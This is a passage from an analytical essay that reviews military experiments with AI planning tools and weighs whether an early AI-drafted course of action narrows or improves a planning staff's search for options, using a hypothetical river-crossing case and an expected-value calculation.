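The comparison in the last row put the human operators at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* that the organizers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training. The operators had one hour, unfamiliar data and about 20 pages of background to remember. One of them was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company with the winning tool had reformatted all the spreadsheets and reworked the written guidance so that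 its software could read them.

The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans the percentages cover. Neither account says which tools were language models, who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which plans a machine had written. Weather had caused trouble for the tools in the second experiment, but the organizers did not fully simulate it and manually announced effects such as airfield closures.

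Even with these reservations, the result bears on whether fixation on an AI draft does harm. If the draft is much more likely to work than the plan a crew would write in the same hour, copying it will often improve the crew's plan. But viability is only a minimum standard, so the result does not show whether the best human plan was better than the best machine plan, or whether a crew that started from a viable draft missed a better one.

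First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that the AI gave the crews "a solid starting point to build from." Henley also reports that operators were skeptical at first but trusted the tools more as the experiment went on. The operators seem to have started from a competent but imperfect draft, which is what fixation research warns about. The Air Force has not reported how much of the AI's output they kept in their final plans, or which other plans they considered.

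Later trials add little on this. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and machines in a related experiment. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (ExecutiveGov) covers a more recent two-week event in the DASH series. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports that software at that event assessed, as they happened, both baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools. Evaluators could measure narrowing with this design by counting the kinds of plan in each run, but the Air Force has published no figures from it.

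### Two experiments at the Army's staff college

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a trial at the college. A staff of 14 students and a team of two students with AI separately carried out mission analysis for the same scenario. The two-person team built several AI agents, each a language model with its own instructions and documents. One covered the order as a whole, one covered intelligence, and a third combined their work into products such as a mission statement and criteria for judging courses of action.

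The two students finished in two hours, including an hour to set up the agents. The article says the 14-person staff took about five hours, although the times it lists for analysis, slides and rehearsal add up to five and a half. Based on the five-hour figure, the staff worked 70 person-hours and the students worked four.

The article rates the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the staff's, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. This rating measures how closely the briefing resembles the staff's, not how good it is. The article judges the AI's problem and mission statements to be clearer than the staff's, but that difference would lower a strict resemblance score. The article does not say who rated the briefing or how.

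Neither team worked from the other's product, so the experiment could not show fixation on a draft. The 90 percent figure is also not a usable baseline for how far a staff agrees with an AI text it has never seen, because there was only one team on each side and the rating was not explained.

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes the college's other experiment, a wargame of two courses of action written by people, in which a language model decided the outcome of each turn. For the first course of action, the students described every friendly action in detail, and the model consistently favored the friendly side. For the second, they gave one copy of the model the same kind of detailed description and gave another copy only the main effort and key tasks. The second copy's results seemed more realistic to the students.

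This finding should worry a staff attached to a plan, because the staff will probably describe that plan in detail. But the experiment involved only one wargame, and the students judged realism by their own sense of it.

In one turn, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model left the friendly force at 75 percent strength and cut the enemy to 40 percent, which the staff thought too optimistic. When they asked why, the model pointed to the aircraft and artillery supporting the attack. The staff realized that they had been assuming this support would have little effect, and reran the turn with weaker support:

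| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The article concludes that the model's logic was sound. The reruns show that the model treated fire support consistently, and exposing a hidden assumption is useful, but they don't show that 75 percent was right, since nobody had an independent estimate. The staff began with one judgment, read the model's explanation and moved toward the model's figure. That shift could have been a correction or anchoring, and the experiment could not distinguish the two. The model also did not propose a third course of action, so the wargame is not evidence that AI widens a staff's options.

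### An assistant that took attention away from the task

The best-controlled of these trials is *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), a study by the simulation company CAE, co-written by a scientist from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The researchers asked ten CAE employees with no military experience to protect a secure site against intruders and other threats. The employees could send a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit or an emergency vehicle.

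Each participant worked through four ten-minute scenarios in varying order. Two scenarios had five threats that came one after another, and two had 14 threats that could overlap. In each pair, the participant had an AI assistant for one scenario and worked alone in the other. The assistant suggested a next step, such as sending a guard to help a lost civilian, and answered typed questions.

| Average per participant | Alone | With the assistant |
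|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated, out of 5 | 100% | 96% |
| Threats investigated, out of 14 | 84% | 67% |
| Threats resolved, out of 5 | 80% | 76% |
| Threats resolved, out of 14 | 42% | 41% |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation, 5 threats | 363 | 269 |
| Seconds spent looking at the simulation, 14 threats | 386 | 312 |

The assistant did not help participants resolve more threats or respond faster. In the busy scenarios, participants investigated about two fewer of the 14 threats with the assistant than without it, a statistically significant drop. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was comparable across conditions, which understates the drop. A company has little reason to publish a disappointing trial of its own prototype, so bias toward the product is less of a concern here than with DASH.

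Eye tracking suggests that distraction caused the harm. Participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less time watching the site. The text window drew their eyes regardless of its content, whereas in the chess experiments a familiar idea kept players' eyes on the wrong squares.

One of the assistant's three language models wrote a complete course of action at the start of each scenario, but only the other two models received it. The participants saw individual steps, so the study did not test what happens when people read a finished plan. Price and colleagues do not report how often participants followed the suggestions, but they list unhelpful advice and ignored advice as possible reasons for the lack of benefit. They recorded both the assistant's messages and the simulation's events, so it should be possible to get a simple measure of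 copying by comparing how often people sent the unit it recommended with how often they sent the same unit when working alone.

The assistant also made things up. It placed the main entrance on the north side of the site without being told where it was, and told a user that more armed units were available when there was only one. The researchers found most of its suggestions credible but did not score its accuracy.

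### A flawed first plan at the Army War College

The closest to an observed case of fixation on an AI draft comes from a wargame at the US Army War College on July 18, 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team of students on a course for theater army staffs. The team had Donovan, a commercial planning system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organizers discouraged the team from using Donovan at first, but the players asked it for solutions as soon as the rules allowed, still early in the game.

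Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored limits on resources. About half an hour into the game, the players realized the plan could not work. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say that the recommendation anchored the team's thinking, discouraged creativity and delayed changes so long that the team nearly lost.

The player's remark is a clear example of automation bias, because he deferred to the machine after his team had found the error. The delay could have been due to fixation or to the ordinary time a team needs to notice a flaw in any plan, including its own. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and they do not report which alternatives the team considered, what its final plan kept from the recommendation, or how long a team without Donovan took to find its mistakes.

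The tool's quality also matters. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that in an earlier wargame that May, Donovan guessed at quantities such as movement times instead of calculating them and reasoned poorly about geography. A better system might have produced a sound first plan, and the same behavior by the team would then have done less harm.

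In another exercise, on July 1, 2025, students preparing to be Army strategists wrote policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's initial recommendation, so they did not simply adopt the first answer they saw. But they left out Taiwan, and the AI did not mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that such systems cannot supply ideas missing from their inputs. The omission is weak evidence about the AI's influence on the students, because the facilitator had seen other students overlook Taiwan too, and thought they did so because it had dropped out of the news.

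### What planning staffs report

Three accounts from military planners describe longer use of AI in settings closer to normal work. None had a comparison group, and the people who used or supervised the tools wrote each account.

| | Brigade staff | US Forces Japan | Marine staff college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Field training at Fort Polk | Actual campaign planning | Four student exercises |
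| Main use of AI | Extracting tasks, drafting orders, asking questions | Producing rival descriptions of the command's role | Mission analysis |
| Evidence | Recollections of three officers | Recollections of one planner | Surveys and usage records |

The brigade belonged to the 101st Airborne Division. Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, who served on its staff, write for the Modern War Institute that they produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. For one order, the plans officer described the operation aloud for 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted draft order.

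The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action themselves at a map, rather than having the AI write them. The captains call this division of labor the most important finding of the exercise. They give sensible reasons for it, but they never tried starting from an AI course of action, so they cannot say whether one would have made their plans worse. The exercise does suggest that a staff can save a lot of time by using AI for orders and paperwork and still do its own thinking about the plan.

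Even so, the staff already had machine-written material when it began drawing courses of action. A tool had extracted the tasks and constraints from the division's order, and the operations officer went into the mission analysis briefing with a partly AI-drafted product. If that product framed the problem too narrowly, the officers might have developed narrow plans by hand without noticing. They caught other mistakes, including reversed phase lines, invented names for control measures, and travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. Careful checking finds errors like these, but it is less likely to find something the draft left out.

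Planners at US Forces Japan used language models to draft descriptions of the headquarters' purpose, which is hard to define because its work mixes military readiness, diplomacy and managing an alliance. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) warns that a neat, balanced draft can hide the fact that nobody has decided which objective matters most. He says he has seen staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision. Such staffs may have been copying the draft's structure, failing to check it or avoiding an argument, and his account does not show which.

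His team responded by generating several descriptions and looking for where each one failed. Every version gave one role priority and distorted the others. The planners eventually recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one. The AI drafts seem to have helped the planners move away from the bad assumption that the mission had to fit a single description. However, the planners had asked for competing versions and looked for faults in them. In the missile acquisition case, the models received the same question each time and mostly repeated one answer.

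Denzel also says that producing many versions exposes plans that only appear distinct. That would help a staff with two throwaway courses of action. But his example concerns the purpose of a headquarters, and he doesn't say how many truly different versions the models produced or how many of those the planners would have thought of themselves.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes students' use of a language model at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, where Chapa, an Air Force officer, taught and Cantu, an Army officer, studied. In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students had access to the model in four of the college's five planning exercises. They used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps.

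Chapa and Cantu conclude that language models are most obviously valuable in divergent thinking, when planners are trying to widen the range of ideas. This goes beyond their data. They count heavy use during mission analysis as support because they treat it as the most divergent part of planning, but students also have long orders to read at that stage and may have wanted only summaries. Usage records show when people opened the tool but don't measure whether they had more kinds of ideas afterward. The students who kept using it later in the process actually reported better answers, perhaps because only the most skilled or enthusiastic users were left.

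Students used the model more outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much keener to use it for planning logistics or information operations. In their own fields, students often found that its answers repeated what they already knew. If this pattern holds in real headquarters, the people who rely most on a draft will have the fewest ideas of their own to compare it with. Students also tended to ask one another instead of the model, so they relied on AI less than participants in the War College's game did.

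Planners have proposed ways to keep people's own ideas in the process, but nobody seems to have tested them. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's at set points. Luke Herrington, who teaches at the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, offers a prompt template in *Stimulating Creativity in Human-Machine Teams* (RealClearWire, 2026). The user must state an idea before asking for anything, and the model must then ask questions and wait for the answers before it writes. Herrington acknowledges that the model will not challenge the user's biases unless the user asks it to. A planner could therefore avoid fixating on the machine's first idea but still fixate on his own, as the chess players did.

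### Questions that remain unmeasured

No published trial seems to have given similar staffs the same mission and shown a complete AI plan to only some of them. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how much copying, narrowing of options or harm a draft causes. Most of the accessible trials are American, and others may exist in classified or less visible sources.

The effect of the draft's timing is also untested. The War College players had to wait before using Donovan, but Wilcox and Metcalf do not say whether the players had sketched their own plan by then. No one has reported how repeated use changes a staff's search for alternatives. Operators in the third DASH experiment came to trust the tools more, which would be reasonable if the tools were usually right, but the Air Force did not report whether the operators explored fewer alternatives as their trust grew.

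Recent research addresses related questions but does not answer these. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares automation bias among West Point cadets and the general public, but it uses a survey with written scenarios, not a planning exercise. In July 2026 the Army tried out COA-GPT, the system that generates complete courses of action, in a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no results from the exercise, and lists how generative AI affects the responsibilities of planning staffs as a subject for future work.

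## What the precedents predict for a staff that sees an AI draft early

Without a trial that compares staffs with and without an early AI draft, predictions have to come from experiments on other people and other tasks. Older research on army staffs helps show how well those experiments apply to military planning. *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviews two decades of studies of how American officers plan, including what they tend to do with the first plan they think of.

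### A river crossing with a known better plan

The river case can show harm only if a better answer is known. Suppose an enemy brigade holds the far bank opposite the town, with its artillery close behind. The AI draft, which sends two brigades across the northern bridges, is then a frontal crossing. It would probably work, but with heavy losses. The draft allows 90 minutes for a crossing that an engineer would estimate at four hours. It also sends both brigades down the same approach road, where their vehicles would queue within range of the enemy's guns.

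A better plan uses a road bridge 45 kilometers to the south, out of range of those guns, where the enemy has posted only a platoon. One brigade pretends to prepare a crossing opposite the town. The other two drive south overnight, take the bridge and attack the defenders from the side. A staff could easily overlook this plan, because the map that came with the order is centered on the town and shows the bridge near the bottom edge.

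Without an AI draft, a good staff might offer the commander a frontal crossing, a pontoon crossing at the quiet stretch of bank, and the distant bridge. The table shows how each mechanism alone would affect those options.

| Mechanism | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | Frontal crossing, two roads | Pontoons, two roads | Distant bridge, two roads |
| Copying of details | Frontal crossing, one road | Pontoons, one road | Distant bridge, one road |
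| First idea steers attention | Frontal crossing at dawn | Frontal crossing at night | Frontal crossing behind smoke |
| Practiced routine, after many similar drafts | Frontal crossing from the usual template | The same, with another brigade leading | The same, starting later |
| Draft uses up an easy idea | The draft itself | Pontoons | Distant bridge |
| Anchoring | Frontal crossing, timed at two and a half hours | Pontoons, also timed too short | Distant bridge, which looks slow beside them |
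| Automation bias | Frontal crossing, road and timing unchecked | Pontoons | Distant bridge |
| Rejection over a single fault | Frontal crossing | Pontoons | Distant bridge, dropped because of the night drive |

Only steered attention and a practiced routine keep the staff from considering the distant bridge. In the other rows the staff still considers it, but may plan it badly, compare it unfairly or reject it for a poor reason. Counting the kinds of plan a staff considered would therefore miss several ways a draft could make the final plan worse.

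### The draft's scheme and its mistakes reappear

The staff will most likely reuse the draft's scheme of maneuver (its overall pattern of movement) and some of its mistakes. Jansson and Smith's students copied features that their brief had ruled out, and engineering professors borrowed from a press with obvious faults. The engineers in Purcell and Gero's experiments mostly took the principle behind an example. The draft's principle is to cross where the enemy is waiting, and officers could rewrite every paragraph without changing that principle.

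Engineers' tendency to copy an example's scheme should carry over to officers, who are as familiar with doctrinal maneuvers as engineers are with standard mechanisms. The tendency to copy an example's mistakes is less certain to carry over, because a staff has two days and some of its members are responsible for roads and timings.

Still, officers can miss a great deal when they review a finished plan. Fallesen describes an experiment in which pairs of officers compared two division plans, one of which included a river crossing. They missed 78 percent of the facts that experts considered necessary, including terrain restrictions and the engineers' bridging capability. Those who ignored the bridging equipment and the enemy's second echelon were the ones who chose the wrong plan. A review like that could easily miss an overloaded road.

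Some staffs would put both brigades on one road even without seeing the AI draft, so the evidence of copying would be how much more often staffs that had read the draft did this than staffs that had not.

### The other options are versions of the draft

The staff's second and third options will probably resemble the draft. In the studies that Sio and colleagues pooled, people who saw examples came up with fewer kinds of ideas. In Kohn and Smith's experiment, students stayed with the topics their partner had suggested.

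Army planners have also stayed close to their own first ideas. In one study Fallesen reviews, two colonels at the Army War College played a corps commander and his operations officer. They produced at most two plans, and the second was a revision of the first. Fallesen also reports that when staffs produce three courses of action, people sometimes call them the "best," the "look-alike" and the "throw-away."

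The direction of this prediction therefore transfers well, but the size of the effect may not. If a staff would otherwise have written variations on its own first plan, an AI draft can't narrow its range of plans much, and might mainly change which plan the staff varies.

If Perttula and Liikkanen are right that examples mostly use up the easy ideas, the staff will probably go on to suggest pontoons or the distant bridge instead. A researcher could test this by looking at what officers add after reading the draft.

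### Members believe they searched widely

Officers who have written three plans for a frontal crossing may sincerely believe they considered every option. The chess players said they were looking for a faster win while their eyes kept returning to the familiar one, and the engineering professors often misjudged how an example had affected them or were unsure.

This prediction transfers only moderately well. The two colonels knew that their second plan was too similar to the first and that they were violating their guidance. Officers who write a throwaway option to fill a quota presumably know what they are doing too. False confidence seems more likely when the variations took real work. A staff that spent hours planning separate fires for the dawn, night and smoke versions has some reason to feel that it explored the problem.

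### A general warning helps unreliably

A commander might tell the staff not to let the draft limit its thinking. General warnings like this helped some people with the water-jar problems but did not reduce copying in the experiments where people designed toys.

Warning a staff will probably have similarly mixed results. The evidence covers several tasks and many participants, and nothing about military planning suggests that general advice would work better in that setting. Officers might try harder to comply because of rank, but the chess players were also making an effort.

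A more specific order might do better. If the commander asks for one plan that crosses outside the range of the enemy's guns, the staff has to look farther along the river. This is an inference from the finding that telling people exactly what to avoid has sometimes reduced copying. To give such an order, the commander has to know which kind of plan is missing.

### A conventional draft narrows more than an unusual one

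Agogué and colleagues found that people had less original ideas after seeing conventional examples and more original ideas after seeing unusual ones. The draft's frontal crossing is conventional, and the order and the map already suggest it. A draft that used the distant bridge would draw the staff's attention to a part of the map it might otherwise ignore.

This prediction is the least certain, because the experiments mostly measured originality. A staff that starts from the distant bridge could search just as narrowly and still end up with a better plan. Officers might also dismiss an unusual draft as a machine's mistake. They risk more by following a strange example than a student sketching a shopping cart does, because they have to defend the plan to the commander.

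### Where the analogy is weakest

The chess players and design students fixated without any practice during the experiments, so a staff might also fixate after reading a single draft. In a closer, military case that Fallesen cites, analysts predicted where an enemy would attack and then received more reports. Their confidence tended to rise whatever they had predicted, and they often treated contradictory reports as neutral or even as deception. One early judgment was enough to produce this effect, but the analysts had made it themselves, whereas the staff would be reading an AI's draft.

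The lack of practice limits how much harm to expect. A staff that discovers in time that its first idea cannot work should be able to think of something else, as the chess experts could.

Another objection is that commanders judge a plan by its effect on the enemy, whereas design researchers often reward novelty. Lower variety or novelty scores therefore shouldn't be treated as harm. However, the chess and bridge-building experiments gave no credit for novelty, and familiar ideas still led some people to worse solutions. Predictability is also a weakness in a military plan in a way that it isn't in a coffee cup design, because an enemy can prepare for it. A defender who has studied the same terrain will expect an attack at the nearest bridges and will have placed his guns there.

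Doctrine requires distinguishable options, but a staff could still produce three versions of one plan and claim that dawn, night and smoke versions are different enough. U.S. Army guidance on sustainment planning also lets a commander who is short of time tell the staff to work on only one course of action. A quick AI draft is most attractive when time is short. According to Fallesen, researchers observed seven planning cycles at a division headquarters, and the staff considered one course of action in three of them and two in the other four.

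Options that really differ may still leave a commander little choice. Small Wars Journal's *Design Thinking and the Development of “Real” Options for Decision-makers* (2011) criticizes joint planners for developing several courses of action to select the best one, so that senior leaders receive something close to a fait accompli. The essay concerns decisions by the president and the secretary of defense, but a staff could do the same to a division commander by presenting the AI draft with two weak alternatives.

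The requirement would protect a staff better if officers looked for differences before they drew up any plans. Brender recommends listing broad ways to counter each risk and building courses of action from the list. At the river, where the enemy's guns are the main risk, the division could suppress them, deceive the enemy about where it will cross, or cross out of range. The draft relies on suppression alone. Brender warns that planners with only one counter to a risk have left themselves no alternative, and a staff that made its list before opening the draft could see that the draft had this problem.

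Wargaming may also expose the draft's flaws. A careful wargame should reveal the queue on the approach road, and the engineer should object when the staff tries to move two brigades across in 90 minutes. But staffs often wargame badly or not at all. In a staff college exercise that Fallesen describes, observers saw only one recognizable wargaming technique, and the students assumed that their own plan would succeed and that the enemy would act as expected. In the experiment with two division plans, seven of the eight teams that estimated equipment losses disagreed with the experts about how the plans compared.

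Fallesen and his colleagues warned that the usual scoring, which adds up scores for many separate events, could also hide a serious danger in the total. In that experiment, the danger in the river-crossing plan came from the combination of a river, darkness and a dug-in enemy.

AI could make wargaming more thorough or more lenient. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's Weasel system helps planners explore possible enemy courses of action, so a staff could use it to test its plan against more than one defender. However, the language model in Small Wars Journal's wargame favored the friendly side when it received a detailed plan, and a complete AI draft would also be detailed.

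Even an excellent wargame tests only the plans the staff gives it. It could lead the staff to use a second road without anyone thinking of the distant bridge. Wargaming should therefore protect a staff more from mistakes copied from the draft than from a narrow search for alternatives. If it shows that the frontal crossing will fail, the staff will have to search again, possibly with only a few hours left.

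The most serious objection is that staffs already have favored ideas before they see a draft. Fallesen cites a study of the 1973 Yom Kippur War which found that planners raised more than one alternative but adopted the first. In a study of a battalion planning its obstacles, officers made 26 of 27 decisions by settling on a workable option without comparing it with others. If staffs normally plan this way, an AI draft may replace one fixation with another.

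The draft's effect would then depend on what the staff would have thought of first without it. If the commander already favors a frontal crossing and the draft proposes one, the draft changes little, except that he may take it as independent support. If the draft uses the distant bridge instead, it could widen the discussion. The draft does the most damage when it keeps an officer from thinking of the distant bridge, which he would otherwise have suggested. This objection doesn't refute the prediction that drafts narrow planning, but it suggests that the average effect could be small and that drafts could narrow planning on some staffs and widen it on others.

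### When a narrower search makes the plan worse

A calculation with invented numbers shows why narrowing and harm can come apart. Suppose the distant-bridge plan is worth 10, and the plan a staff falls back on if it misses the distant bridge is worth 5. Without a draft, a staff finds and chooses the better plan with probability 0.4. The expected value of its final plan is

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.

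Now suppose that reading the draft halves the probability of finding the better plan to 0.2, and that the staff uses the draft if it misses that plan. If the draft is worth *d*, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × *d*.

| Value of the draft | Expected value of the final plan | Change from 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 6.8 | −0.2 |
| 6.25 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7.6 | +0.6 |
| 8 | 8.4 | +1.4 |

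The narrowing is equally severe in every row, but the average plan gets worse only if the draft is worth less than 6.25. A draft worth 6 lowers the average even though it is better than the staff's own fallback plan.

Among 100 hypothetical staffs, 20 would find the distant bridge with or without the draft. Another 20 would find it on their own but miss it after reading the draft, so each loses 10 − *d*. The remaining 60 would miss it either way, and each gains *d* − 5 by using the draft instead of its own fallback plan. With a draft worth 7, the losses total 60 points and the gains total 120. With a draft worth 6, the losses total 80 and the gains total 60.

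The break-even point depends on how much the draft narrows the search. If the draft lowers the probability of finding the distant bridge from 0.4 to 0.3, it must be worth about 5.7 to break even. If it lowers that probability to zero, it must be worth 7. A better staff can need a better draft. If a staff would find the bridge with probability 0.8 on its own and the draft halves that to 0.4, the draft must be worth about 8.3.

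The value of seeing a draft early also depends on how reliable the draft is. Suppose a draft is worth 7 when it works and nothing when it doesn't, and the staff never notices when it doesn't. It would have to work about 89 percent of the time to break even. In the Air Force's second experiment, according to the U.S. Department of War, adjusting a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations in one case from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. With these invented values, a draft that works 70 percent of the time gives an expected value of 5.9, and one that works 90 percent of the time gives just over 7. The comparison is biased against the AI draft because it assumes that the staff's own plans always work.

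The fall from 0.4 to 0.2 could happen without any narrowing. Staffs with the draft might think of the distant bridge as often as other staffs, but half of those that do might then reject it because of the night drive, much as some of Layton and colleagues' pilots rejected the better route. The final plans would be just as bad as if the staffs had never thought of the bridge.

### The best case for an early draft

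An early draft could improve planning because most staffs have more trouble finding time to make a scheme work than coming up with one. Fallesen reports that 64 percent of division and corps units had unsatisfactory plans in a set of exercises summarized in 1992. At brigade level and below, 70 percent of fire support plans did not support the commander's scheme of maneuver. If the draft settles the scheme on the first morning, the staff has almost two days to work on roads, timings and artillery.

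Some experimental evidence also favors choosing early. In a 1992 study that Fallesen describes, Lussier had groups solve a complicated resource problem. Some groups compared several options side by side, some worked as they naturally would, and some quickly picked a candidate solution and developed it. The groups that picked early produced much better solutions than the other groups. In a related experiment, encouraging groups to compare options side by side did not improve their solutions.

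Some of the officers who compared two division plans also abandoned an early preference. In all ten teams that followed set procedures, at least one member had reached a conclusion before the formal comparison. In five of those teams someone later changed his mind, and in four of the five he switched to the correct plan. Five teams are too few to prove much, but officers choosing between finished military plans are closer to a staff with an AI draft than design students are.

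The draft may also be better than what the staff would write. According to Henley, the best AI tool in the Air Force's third experiment produced workable plans about twice as often as the human operators did. A computer's suggestion also steered some pilots away from headwinds they had not checked. A staff that adopts and improves a sound draft could do better than one that considers five schemes and finishes none.

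This case is strong, but it supports deciding early more than it supports reading a draft before mission analysis. Lussier's groups developed a candidate they had chosen themselves, so they had already given the problem some thought. The officers who compared two plans already had an alternative, and nobody tested whether they could have thought of a third. The resource problem also wasn't tactical and involved no enemy.

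Practical experience fits this narrower conclusion. The brigade captains writing for the Modern War Institute say a staff with a structured draft works very differently from one "staring at empty paragraphs at hour four," but they meant a draft of the mission analysis, not of the courses of action. They also used an AI tool to generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the fire plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. A staff could get much of the benefit of an early draft by using AI for this kind of work first and having it draft a plan later.

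### What would count against each side

A randomized trial with blind judging could use the river case with few changes. Researchers would measure copying by checking whether staffs repeated the planted mistake, and would use the distant bridge to tell whether they had missed a better plan.

Several results would count against the view that early drafts are dangerous:

- Staffs with the draft consider the distant bridge as often as other staffs, and choose it as often.
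- They remove the single approach road from their plans, so the mistake appears no more often than it does without the draft.
- Their final plans score at least as well even when the draft is mediocre.

Other results would count against the view that early drafts help:

- The time saved does not go into better roads, timings and fires.
- Final plans score worse with a mediocre draft, and no better with a good one.
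- Staffs that receive the same draft after mission analysis produce better plans than staffs that receive it before.

If good drafts improved plans and mediocre ones made them worse, as in the calculation, each side would be right about some drafts. The practical question would then be whether a headquarters could tell which kind it had before starting work.

The trial would need about 80 staffs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 at the usual significance level. With nine people in each staff, that is more than 1,400 planners. Using pairs of officers, as the experiment with two division plans did, would reduce the number to about 320 but leave out rank and most of the division of labor. An effect of that size could easily exist in real headquarters without anyone noticing it from a few exercises.
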